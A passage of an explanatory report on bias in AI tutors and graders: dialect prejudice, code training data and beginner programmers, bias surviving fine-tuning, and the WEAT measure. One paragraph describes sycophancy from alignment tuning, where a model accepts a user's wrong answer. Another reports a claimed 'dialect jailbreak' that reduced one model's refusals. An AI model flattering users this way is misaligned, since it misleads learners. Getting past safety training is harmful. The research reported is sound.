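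When both tweets appeared in the same prompt, the gaps grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Bias is therefore a greater risk in a program that ranks a class's essays against each other than in a tutor that comments on one pupil's draft.

The most extreme results come from *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025), which paired 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects with standard German versions and had ten models assign adjectives to the two writers. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated", which means it assigned every adjective in that category to the dialect writer and every opposite adjective to the standard German writer. The score is so high partly because the model had to pick one of the two writers for each adjective, so a slight but consistent preference could produce a 1.

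Bui and colleagues also asked models to make decisions, such as which of two students preparing for a final exam should be recommended "strategic planning" and which a "last-minute" approach. Across these scenarios, nearly every model made stereotyped choices more often than chance. When the cue was the dialect text itself, the larger model in a family was more biased than the smaller one in all 22 comparisons with a significant difference. Standard German with half its words randomly garbled produced less bias than dialect on nearly all traits, so the models were reacting to more than apparent errors.

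In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten open models with adjectives that a landlord, neighbour or flatmate might apply to someone, and found much smaller effects. Negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after African American Language than after standard American English, and 13% more likely after Nigerian Pidgin, with effect sizes of only 0.18 and 0.12. The dialects shifted the probabilities only modestly more than the baseline, which compared "the person who likes red" with "the person who likes blue".

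For Nigerian Standard English the result was the opposite, with negative adjectives about 15% less likely than for the American standard. An association with Nigeria is therefore not enough to produce a penalty, though a language model wrote the Nigerian versions and they may not be typical.

The models' unfamiliarity with the dialects probably explains part of what Abdullah and Orji found. The models were worst at predicting text in African American Language and Nigerian Pidgin. After Pidgin, "loud" and "quiet" both became more likely, which no coherent stereotype would produce. In the German study, garbled text did not reproduce the bias, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the full explanation. Still, a score from a single adjective is weak evidence of a stereotype unless the score for the opposite adjective moves in the other direction.

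Some models also link a way of writing to a social group without a clear judgement of worth. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) studied Straattaal, an urban variety of Dutch with many words from migrants' languages, in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. Both the models and 83 native speakers of Dutch linked its vocabulary with people from a migration background, and the link was stronger in larger and newer models. The link is partly accurate, but it could let stereotypes about migrants affect a pupil who never mentioned her family. Oldenhof and colleagues warn against concluding from such results that a model has an unconscious mind. For a model, "implicit" describes how researchers measured the bias, and "hidden" bias is bias that direct questions fail to reveal.

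There is less evidence on second-language writers. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models rated learners' Japanese below native writing, but by a smaller margin than Japanese readers did. The penalty was largest for fluency, where a lower rating may be fair. No comparable matched test for second-language English seems to exist.

### Dialect compared with a stated identity

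Naming a writer's dialect does not prevent bias. In the German study, it usually produced more bias than the dialect text did, and Kondapally and colleagues found the same for two of their three models when both tweets were in one prompt. These results need not contradict those of Hofmann and colleagues, who named race rather than dialect. Preference training may have improved how models describe African Americans without changing how they respond to a dialect's name.

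In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested the effects of stated identity and dialect in one experiment. They gave Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 about 2,200 openings of Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, with an instruction to respond in one sentence. In some versions, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, he stated no identity, and the instruction was in African American Language, Singlish (the local English of Singapore) or standard English.

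Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to respond properly 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were refusals on policy grounds. The rest were "soft" refusals, such as asking the user for the full prompt:

| Instruction to Gemma | Soft refusals |
|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 |
| African American Language, no stated identity | 116 |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 |

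The white and Singaporean statements account for the remaining 848. Haq and Saldías call the drop from 630 to 116 a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training. The counts support a weaker claim for African American Language, which had slightly more refusals than standard English without a stated identity. Most of the drop came from leaving out the identity, and only Singlish had fewer refusals than standard English without one.

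Stating an identity and writing in dialect had opposite effects on tone. Haq and Saldías used a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how negatively a text portrays people, and compared each response with the original Wikipedia sentence. Relative to the matching white condition, saying "Black" lowered the score by 0.005 and using the dialect raised it by 0.006. For Singaporeans, the figures were 0.008 lower and 0.016 higher. Shifts this small would be hard to notice in a single answer, but some individual answers differed visibly. Asked about the politician Jesse Jackson Jr., the models were vague about his legal trouble when users said they were Black or Singaporean. When the instruction was in dialect, the models mentioned his conviction or prison term, which makes for a better answer in a history assignment.

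The dialect cue in this experiment was a single opening line beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The researchers drafted it with a language model and checked it against linguistic descriptions, but did not consult native speakers. The sentence to complete was in standard English. The results may therefore reflect one very casual line more than the dialect in general.

### A pupil who writes to a tutor in dialect

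None of these researchers tested pupils, school essays or a working tutor. But their results suggest that a school could miss a tutor's bias against pupils who write in African American Language if it checks only whether the tutor treats Black pupils fairly. The school would also need to compare the tutor's responses to the same content in African American Language and in standard English, preferably using messages written by pupils who speak the dialect.

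The claim that the dialect would change how the tutor teaches her is an inference. Tutors aren't asked to describe learners with adjectives, so an association with "ignorant" would do harm only if it led to an easier exercise, a vaguer comment or a lower mark. The job and court experiments show that dialect can change a decision when a model has almost no other information about a person. An essay contains far more information, which might outweigh the dialect, or the dialect might affect how the model assesses the argument. The marking of non-standard writing therefore needs to be tested separately.

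A pupil who asks for help in her own dialect could also get more wrong answers, even if the model does not stereotype her. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports that GPT-4 answered 81.7% of a set of exam questions correctly in standard English and 74.8% in African American English, even with a prompt meant to help it recognise the dialect. GPT-4 is an old model, and the gap may have narrowed since, because larger models read the dialect better.

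A learner could avoid some of this bias by writing to the tutor in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which speakers of African American Language describe switching to mainstream English for other language technology, and some found the extra work frustrating and alienating.

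## Code training data and beginning programmers

Models that tutor programming learn from public code as well as web text. Most of that code is finished work by experienced programmers, with names and comments in English. Beginners write code that only partly works, describe it in everyday words and may think about it in Arabic or Portuguese. A model could therefore misread their requests, rewrite their correct solutions in an expert's style, or help them less effectively in their own language.

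### What public code collections contain

StarCoder's developers published the make-up of the training data for the model, which was released in 2023 for writing code. They started from The Stack, a collection of public projects from the code-sharing site GitHub in 358 programming languages. According to *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), they kept the 86 languages that had more than 500 megabytes of code or ranked among the 50 most popular.

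Code training data contains far more of some programming languages than others. *StarCoder* (2023) lists 7.9% of the training data as Python, but only 0.03% as Scheme and 0.004% as Racket, two languages with a long history in introductory courses. The last round of cleaning removed 12% of the Racket files and less than 1% of the Python files. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes two corpora for the next generation of models. The smaller has 17 widely used programming languages. The larger has 619, but the roughly 600 extra languages supply only about a third of its text.

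*How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) describes the training data of code models as largely professional code, but doesn't measure the share. GitHub presumably holds some homework too, but few of the failed attempts behind it. A pupil writing a program to draw a snowman may run it five times with the head in the wrong place, then share only the sixth version or nothing at all.

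English dominates even in code from non-English-speaking countries. *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier* (Prather, Leinonen and colleagues, 2024) cites the request in Python's style guide that programmers from these countries write their comments in English.

Scratch, a language in which children program by snapping coloured blocks together, is probably very rare in these corpora. Its users have shared tens of millions of projects, but they did so on Scratch's own website, and each project file mixes code with pictures and sounds.

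### Missing words or missing information

Nguyen and colleagues asked 120 students at three US colleges to describe short programs to Codex, then OpenAI's model for code. All had taken exactly one programming course. Each student got eight of 48 problems, presented as a function's name with sample inputs and outputs so that students couldn't copy an expert's wording. Codex wrote a program from the student's description, software tested it, and the student could try again. Only 24% of attempts worked, and students eventually solved 57% of their problems, although the researchers had checked that Codex could solve all 48 from a good description.

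A model trained on expert code may fail on beginners' prompts because of the words they use or because they leave out necessary information. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, tested both explanations on *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a public set of 1,749 prompts by 80 beginning programming students.

To test the first explanation, the researchers marked the technical terms in 953 prompts, replaced them with other words that students use, and had two versions of Llama 3.1 write programs from the prompts before and after each swap. Replacing loose terms with standard ones did not reliably improve the programs, but some swaps to looser terms made them worse. Replacing "list" with "set" did harm because a set is a different data type in Python, and replacing "return" with "print" did harm because a function that prints its answer does not pass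 it back to the test.

For the second, experts listed the facts, or "clues", that a description of each problem should contain. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they included every clue and 40% when at least one was missing. One student asked for a function that adds tax to a grocery bill. For $14.43 of groceries and 7% tax, code that follows the student's description returns 15.4401, but the test expected 15.44. Codex had received the function's name, its inputs and the description, but not the sample answers that showed the rounding. The program passed once the student asked for two decimal places.

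The experts chose the clues partly by looking at successful prompts, so some link with success was built in. The paper also says that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail", which is stronger than its own 40% figure supports. The word swaps are better evidence about cause, and they suggest that expert vocabulary in the training data explains little of the difficulty. A human tutor could not have guessed the rounding rule from that description either, but might have asked to see an example. Teaching a model tutor to ask such questions would probably help beginners more than teaching them jargon.

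A few prompts failed even though they included every clue. One student asked for the total mass of the planets in a table and wrote "if the key is a planet", which a teacher would be unlikely to misread. But the function's input was also called "planets", and the model wrote code that checked whether each entry was in the table, which is always true.

These models are old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of StudentEval on models from 2025 or 2026, which are much better at programming and may fill in many missing details correctly. Some newer evidence suggests that wording still matters. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) reports a test of code for data analysis in which GLM4 scored between 54 and 61 on Python tasks with expert phrasing and between 13 and 16 with novice phrasing. If the novice versions also contained less information, part of that gap comes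 from missing details, as with the decimal places.

### Correct code in an unfamiliar style

One of the 48 problems asks for a function that raises every number in a list to a given power. A beginner might write:

```python
def exp(lst, val):
    result = []
    for i in lst:
        result.append(i ** val)
    return result
```

Codex often wrote this instead:

```python
def exp(lst, val):
    return [i ** val for i in lst]
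```

Both are correct, but the second uses a list comprehension, a compact form that experienced Python programmers favour. Wellesley College teaches list comprehensions in its first programming course, while Oberlin College does not. When Codex's code contained one, Wellesley students said they would have written similar code in 20 of 33 cases, and Oberlin students in 9 of 24. This gap fits the difference in teaching, but with so few answers it could be chance.

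Unfamiliar style may also make code harder to follow. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 32 students five tasks each. The students first predicted three outputs of a function from a written description, then predicted what a program by the model Code Llama would return for the same inputs. They got all three right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the programs. Eighteen students mentioned Python features they did not know, and one had never seen two colons used as in `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word.

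Style only partly explains the low score. Half the programs contained deliberate errors, and students often predicted what the code should do instead of what it did. Programs with loops, list comprehensions or recursion were not clearly harder than simpler ones, though the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

Neither experiment gave a model a beginner's working solution to see whether it would replace the loop. The nearest evidence is about repairs. *ScratchEval* (Si, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 Scratch projects, each with one planted error and a known small fix, and describes models that make much larger changes than necessary. If a game does not reset the score at the start of a level, one block solves the problem, but models often add further logic or edit unrelated parts. With such a repair, a pupil may get a working game without finding out which block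 she forgot.

### Asking for help in another language

Prather and colleagues had students in Saudi Arabia, New Zealand and Portugal write prompts in Arabic, Chinese and Portuguese asking a model for programs. The students saw up to three problems and could revise their prompts as often as they liked. The counts below include only prompts written in the student's own language, apart from programming terms.

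| Language | Students who solved the first problem | Prompts | Prompts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 27 of 42 | 1,123 | 55 (5%) |
| Chinese | 12 of 12 | 40 | 6 (15%) |
| Portuguese | 21 of 22 | 428 | 76 (18%) |

Most students eventually succeeded, but those writing in Arabic needed about 20 prompts for each success, compared with about six in Portuguese. Several said they could express themselves better in Arabic but that the model understood them less well.

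Prather and colleagues suggest that scarce training data may explain this, since Arabic makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl. Their design cannot confirm it, because the students writing in Arabic asked for programs in Java while the others asked for Python, those writing in Chinese were postgraduates, and no group of native English speakers was included for comparison. Among the students who spoke Chinese, prompts almost entirely in English worked 6 times out of 26, or 23%, but three more successes in Chinese would have matched that rate. The exercise also favoured English, because the tests required functions with English names such as "scramble". One student's program passed only after the prompt stated the function's name.

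Other results vary by task and model. *How Natural Language Proficiency Shapes GenAI Code for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) reports that prompts in more proficient English can produce better code, but not with every model. *EmbeddedKittens* (2026), a study of Scratch programs, cites an earlier test with images in which Chinese descriptions lowered performance by only 2% or 3%. None of these experiments changed the language of the comments in a pupil's code, so they don't show whether an AI tutor interprets a program less accurately when its comments are in Arabic.

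A language barrier can also affect how learners understand the tutor. In the experiment by Zi and colleagues, students raised without English correctly predicted 68% of the outputs from English descriptions, compared with 88% for those raised only in English. The groups showed no such difference when they read the code. A tutor that explains programs in English may therefore put students raised without English at a disadvantage.

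### Scratch and other block languages

Language models predict ordinary code well partly because it is full of repeated brackets, keywords and punctuation. Block languages remove most of these to make programming easier for children. Griebl, Fein and colleagues found in *On the Applicability of Language Models to Block-Based Programs* (2023) that this makes Scratch programs harder to predict, though the models they tried were still usable. Early chatbots also did badly on questions about pictures of Scratch code. GPT-4o correctly answered 40.7% of the Chinese versions in *ScratchEval* (2024), which is separate from the later repair benchmark of the same name.

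Most tools now turn the blocks into text before passing them to a model, as *LitterBox+* (Fein, Obermüller and Fraser, 2025) does. *NL2Scratch* (Do, Ballenghien and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write such text from 800 descriptions of real Scratch programs. GPT-4.1 produced valid Scratch code 52.8% of the time from instructions alone, and 97.6% of the time when the prompt also included 20 similar examples. Much of the weakness therefore came from unfamiliarity with the notation, which a developer can fix without retraining the model.

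The same paper reports that only 18.9% of GPT-4.1's programs matched every detail of the description, even with examples. That figure probably understates the model's ability, because 88.2% matched the original Scratch program in every detail on the same measure. So in most of the apparent failures, the original program would not have matched its own description either. A language model had polished the descriptions, so the test is also weak evidence of how GPT-4.1 would handle requests in a child's own words.

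Models are much worse at showing a child where to put a Scratch block than at working out which block she needs. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *See, Plan, Snap*, gave models 83 Scratch tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, solved 78% when it could give commands such as "add block". When systems had to drag blocks across the screen, the best one solved only 14%, mainly because it dropped them in the wrong place. Newer models may well do better. The result matters much more for a tutor that demonstrates on screen than for one that explains in words.

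### When a gap in experience becomes a gap between groups

Most of these results compare beginners with experts. A tool that serves beginners badly is not necessarily biased against any one social group, because beginners come from all of them, but it can still widen differences between groups that start with unequal experience.

Suppose the tutor used in Northgate and Southgate handles 80% of requests well from pupils who have programmed before and 50% from those who have not (these numbers are also invented). If 60% of Northgate's pupils and 20% of Southgate's have programmed before, the tutor handles 68% of requests well in Northgate and 56% in Southgate. It treats equally experienced pupils alike, so a paired test that changed only the name of the town would find no difference. To find the gap, a school would have to compare results on real requests from both towns.

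Nguyen and colleagues compared groups of students by how often their prompts produced working code when run repeatedly through StarCoder. The average was 17% for students who had programmed only in their first course and 24% for those with other experience. It was also 17% for the 23 students who were the first in their family to go to college, against 23% for the rest. The researchers tested each factor separately, so less experience may explain some of the gap for first-generation students. They also made seven comparisons, and seven independent tests have a 30% chance of producing at least one result that passes the usual 5% threshold by luck.

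Results did not differ reliably by the language students grew up with. All the students attended selective US colleges that require fluent English, so we can infer little from this about a 13-year-old who is still learning English.

The evidence that code corpora cause differences between social groups is weak. None of these experiments varied only a cue about the learner's social group in a programming request, and none varied the amount of beginners' code in a model's training data and then compared the help that different groups received. Models may give worse help with programming languages that are scarce in their training data, but the success of 20 examples in Scratch shows that this scarcity does not always determine how well a finished tool works.

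### Models trained on students' own code

Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, tried to supply the missing half-finished work. They used traces from Pencil Code, a free website where students program with blocks or text. Each trace contains the successive versions of a program that a student ran. They trained some models on whole traces and others only on the last version of each program, then had the models predict what a particular student would write for a particular assignment.

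BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences from 0 to 1, measured similarity to the student's actual final program. The models in this comparison had a billion parameters, and the two training sets held equal amounts of distinct text.

| Test | Final programs only | Whole traces |
|---|---|---|
| Known student, known assignment | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| New student, known assignment | 0.246 | 0.276 |
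| Known student, new assignment | 0.042 | 0.059 |

Training on traces helped a little in every test. Since the scores barely fell for new students, the model had learned more than the habits of particular people. But it did very badly on new assignments, so much of what it learned was probably how students tackle familiar tasks. A smaller model trained on traces also reproduced some of the students' working patterns, including how often they moved away from their eventual solution before returning to it.

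A model used as a simulated student is meant to copy students' mistakes. *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners* (2026) describes small models trained on real students' Python submissions and the test results and error messages those students received. These models imitated students' debugging more closely than large models that were only prompted to act like students. A developer could use such models to test a tutor's hints before real learners see them.

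A tutor has to recognise a mistake and help the student correct it, and imitation alone does not achieve this. Ross and colleagues made some progress by steering a model towards more correct programs that stayed close to the student's own style. This could also make a tutor less likely to replace a beginner's loop with an expert's shortcut.

A model trained on data from many students may still imitate some groups of students better than others. The Pencil Code records cover more than a million usernames, but each trace carries only a scrambled student ID, a title, the programs and their times. Researchers cannot check the model for this bias without knowing students' first languages or backgrounds.

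## Whether bias survives fine-tuning, including on student writing

The bias transfer hypothesis is that a model's biases survive fine-tuning, so a stereotype learned in pretraining affects what the finished tool does. In a weaker version, pretraining accounts for most of the tool's bias but not all of it. The rival view is that the fine-tuning data determine the tool's bias. A company that fine-tunes a model on marked student essays should look for a fairer base model if the hypothesis is right, but spend the money on checking the teachers' marks if the rival view is right.

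The fine-tuning experiment in *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* measured how well a model predicted whether pupils would answer correctly. It didn't measure the model's bias, so it doesn't show whether bias survives fine-tuning. Most of the relevant experiments come from outside education, and several used models that are now old.

### Evidence for the fine-tuning data

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* and found little support for it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early pretrained model, to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The fine-tuned model correctly recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original biography said "he" as when it said "she".

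The researchers then used a debiasing algorithm to weaken the pretrained model's links between pronouns and jobs before fine-tuning it, but the ratio for surgeons stayed at about 1.3. They also replaced all the pretrained weights with random numbers, so that the model learned only from the biographies. Its pattern of bias across the 28 occupations was still nearly the same as the pretrained version's, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical pattern.

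A regression also supported this conclusion. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of correct guesses for women to those for men. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias, about as much as the debiasing algorithm achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

These results don't show that pretraining contributes nothing. Web text and the biographies both come from a society in which most surgeons are men, so removing the stereotype from one leaves it in the other. A better test would use fine-tuning data without the bias. Steed and colleagues nearly had such data in a second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where they removed all mentions of 50 identity terms, such as "gay", from the fine-tuning data. The model without pretraining then lost its original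 pattern of bias (the correlation between old and new was 0.09), but the pretrained model kept almost all of it (0.93).

When the researchers balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the pattern of bias hardly changed either. A company that collects equal numbers of essays from Northgate and Southgate may therefore still end up with a biased grader.

### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

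Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, studied programs that classify images, but their explanation of why a bias can survive applies more widely. It starts from a logistic regression, the same kind of program as the GPT-3 filter. For an essay with features x, weights w and a correct answer y (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), each training step subtracts a small multiple of

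(σ(w · x) − y) × x

from the weights, where σ(w · x) is the predicted probability of a pass. The change is always a multiple of x. If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never moves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader uses two features, argument strength and the presence of dialect, and that pretraining gave them weights of 1 and −0.8. A company then fine-tunes the grader on essays in standard English only. The weight for argument strength rises to 1.5, but the weight for dialect stays at −0.8 because that feature was zero in every training essay. A standard English essay with an argument strength of 1 now has an 82% chance of passing, while the same essay in dialect has a 67% chance. If the company had included dialect essays with fair marks, training would have pushed the dialect weight towards zero.

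Real networks have many layers and their features overlap, so fine-tuning can also change associations that don't appear in the new data. Salman and colleagues pretrained a model on a large image set in which some of the dog photographs had a yellow square added, then fine-tuned it on new images without squares. Adding the square to a test image still caused mistakes, though fewer when they had retrained the whole network than when they had retrained only its last layer. They then added the square to random images in the new training set, so that it no longer predicted anything. Retraining the whole network on these images removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not.

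The same happened with a more natural bias. A model trained on photographs of mostly older men and younger women learned to judge men as old. Retraining its last layer on equal numbers of old and young people of each sex did not remove the bias.

Fine-tuning a school tool on fairly marked essays is therefore most likely to correct a bias if the essays include the cue that triggers it and the developer retrains enough of the model. A lack of examples containing the cue may also explain why preference training left the dialect prejudice in Hofmann and colleagues' study largely unchanged.

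Reductions in bias can also survive further training. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes a method that reduces bias in one round of fine-tuning before a second round for the actual task. Steed and colleagues cite it as evidence that the first round can help.

### Changing the pretraining text

A more direct test of pretraining changes only the text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pretrained copies of RoBERTa on left-leaning or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit, after filtering out hate speech. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same examples to detect hate speech and misinformation.

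The copies' overall accuracy on one set of hate speech examples ranged only from 88.3% to 88.8%, but their scores differed more when broken down by who the hate speech was aimed at. The table gives their scores in percent.

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
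| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities and right-leaning models are better at detecting it against dominant groups. The first claim holds for both kinds of training source, but the second is less certain because the model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst at detecting hate speech against men.

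The gaps are only one or two points, and the partisan text was added after RoBERTa's original pretraining. Still, this is evidence that pretraining text can affect a finished tool even when the fine-tuning data are identical. It also shows a risk in comparing base models by average accuracy, because two essay graders could agree with teachers equally often overall while making their mistakes on different pupils.

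### Models adapted by prompts alone

Many companies do not fine-tune a model and adapt it only by writing instructions for it. Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, tested whether gender bias carries over in this case, using sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The mechanic called the nurse because he was late." They measured how much more often a model linked each occupation to "he" than to "she", first by comparing the model's probabilities for continuing the text, then by asking it multiple-choice questions.

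The two sets of biases correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models. When the prompt asked for answers that promote gender equality, the correlations stayed at 0.92 or higher.

These figures show less than they seem to. Both measurements used the same model weights, so they should match closely. The "pretrained" models had also already been instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned on instructions and good responses. Also, a correlation reflects the pattern of a bias but not its size. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be exactly 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, yet the correlation was 0.94.

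In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) compared bias in base models with bias in their instruction-tuned versions. The correlations were 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B. Average bias fell from 41% to 34% in Mistral and from 31% to 29% in Falcon, but its pattern barely changed. The researchers stress that they measured correlation and did not establish a cause.

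They also tried prompts designed to reduce bias. One method asks the question with neutral placeholders in place of the loaded words, then asks again with the original words. It cut the average bias of Llama 3 8B from about 27% to 6%, but in Mistral and Falcon the pattern of bias hardly changed. Telling Llama to reconsider its answer made its bias slightly worse. So a company can't assume that an instruction to treat all pupils fairly will work on its own model just because it worked on another.

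### Swapping the fine-tuning data between models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases come from pretraining or from the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, repeating each combination three times with different random settings. Similar biases among models that share a base would suggest that the biases come from pretraining, while similar biases among models that share a dataset would suggest that they come from the fine-tuning data.

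They scored each of the 12 resulting models on 32 biases, mostly errors of reasoning such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, and calculated how far apart the models' scores were.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Fine-tuning dataset | 1.24 | 1.28 |

Models that shared a base model had more similar scores than models that shared a dataset. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned. But even models with the same base were far from identical, so the result supports at most the weaker version of the hypothesis. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so differences between them may not come from their pretraining corpora. Only a few of the 32 biases, such as stereotyping, concern social groups.

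Testing only the base model can miss bias that appears after fine-tuning. On a measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the base versions of OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. After fine-tuning on their usual datasets, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most OLMo versions still scored negative and most T5 versions positive, which suggests that the choice of base model strongly affected the later bias.

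Other biases may arise mostly after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines cases in which a cue in the prompt sways a model's answer, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Such cues rarely swayed most base models, and the paper attributes the problem largely to alignment tuning, the later training meant to make models helpful and safe. A tutoring model that accepts a confident pupil's wrong answer may therefore have developed this tendency after pretraining.

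### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ most in how closely the fine-tuning data related to the bias. Steed and colleagues trained their model for a single task on hundreds of thousands of biographies, which were full of the stereotype the study measured. General instruction datasets contain far fewer examples relevant to any one stereotype, so they provide less training signal to change a model's bias.

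Steed and colleagues also used one measure of bias before fine-tuning and another after it, which can make two related biases look unrelated. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure throughout and argue that mismatched measures explain many of the earlier negative results. The type of model may also affect the results, since RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words and is much smaller than the models that write text today.

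On this evidence, an essay grader fine-tuned on thousands of marked essays will probably learn the biases in those marks, at least for groups with many essays in the data. Biases from pretraining are more likely to remain for pupils whose writing rarely appears in those essays. A tutor adapted only by prompts will probably keep the pattern of its model's biases, though a good prompt may reduce them. Nobody has yet confirmed these predictions with school essays.

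A developer with access to the training process can check them by copying the swap. Suppose the writing tutor's company has two base models and two sets of marked essays, and measures how many points lower each combination marks an essay when the pupil is from Southgate (the numbers are invented):

| | Essay set 1 | Essay set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Base model B | 1.0 | 0.6 |

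Changing the base model cuts the gap by 2 points and changing the essays cuts it by 0.4, so most of the difference comes from the base model. If only the combination of model A and set 1 had a large gap, the gap could not be attributed to either one alone. Each combination needs several training runs, because Itzhak and colleagues found that random settings alone changed some bias scores substantially.

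The swap can't show what in the base model is responsible. To find out, a developer would have to vary the pretraining text, as Feng and colleagues did.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The research on student writing uses the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word inside a model. Words used in similar ways have similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, from −1 to 1.

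WEAT takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as words for career and family. For each target word w, it calculates

s(w, A, B) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B

A positive value means that w is closer to career words than to family words. The effect size compares the two sets of names:

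d = (average s for X − average s for Y) / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

Suppose s is 0.09 for Max, 0.03 for Jan, 0.03 for Anna and −0.03 for Lena. The averages are 0.06 for the male names and 0 for the female names, and the standard deviation is 0.042, so d is 1.41. The highest possible value is 2, which occurs when all the male names share one value and all the female names share a lower one. The effect size is large here even though the similarities differ by only a few hundredths, because the formula divides by their spread. The effect size measures how consistently the model separates the two sets of names, but not whether the separation would ever change a sentence the model writes.

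### German students' peer reviews

*Bias at a Second Glance* (Wambsganss, Swamy and colleagues, 2022) used WEAT to trace bias from student writing into fine-tuned models. The researchers collected 9,165 reviews in which master's students at a German-speaking university commented on each other's business plans. Nine tests covered gender, native and foreign names, and general associations such as flowers with pleasant words.

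The researchers found almost no bias in the reviews themselves. But they searched for sentences that contained both a target word and an attribute word, and found only six in the entire collection. Students discussing a business plan seldom write about insects or mention each other's names. The result is weak evidence that the reviews are fair, and it doesn't show whether students reviewed men's and women's plans equally generously.

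They also trained simple embeddings on the reviews alone. Eight of the nine tests could not run because the necessary words were missing. The ninth linked careers more closely with female names than with male names, the reverse of the usual stereotype, with an effect size of −0.75. For the last three years of reviews, the score was −0.91 overall, but 0.39 for reviews by men and 0 for reviews by women. With results this inconsistent, the measure is probably picking up a lot of noise.

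The three pretrained German models gave different results. The next table shows some of their effect sizes before and after fine-tuning on the reviews. This paper rescaled the effect sizes to run from −1 to 1.

| Association | BERT | T5 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native names with pleasant words, foreign names with unpleasant ones | 0.48 → 0.85 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 0.64 → 0.62 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.61 → 0.44 | −0.56 → −0.46 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
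| Maths with male words, arts with female words | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.73 → 0.51 | 0.14 → 0.01 |
| Average change over all nine tests, ignoring direction | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

(The paper's text gives average effect sizes of 1.25 for BERT and 1.75 for GPT-2 on the three tests of native and foreign names. Neither is possible on this scale, and the scores in its appendix average 0.54 and 0.67.)

GPT-2 hardly changed, which fits the bias transfer hypothesis. BERT fits neither view well, because its bias against foreign names rose sharply after training on reviews that almost never paired names with pleasant or unpleasant words. Fine-tuning may have shifted the embeddings of foreign names as a side effect of learning something else.

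There is also reason to doubt that BERT is especially changeable. When the researchers fine-tuned it separately on reviews by men and by women from the last three years, eight of its nine scores stayed within 0.02 of the pretrained model's. The large shift may need more text, or it may partly be an accident of one training run. The differences between the three models could also come from their training tasks as well as the type of model, since BERT filled in missing words, T5 translated the reviews from English into German and GPT-2 predicted the next word.

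### From biased embeddings to students' texts

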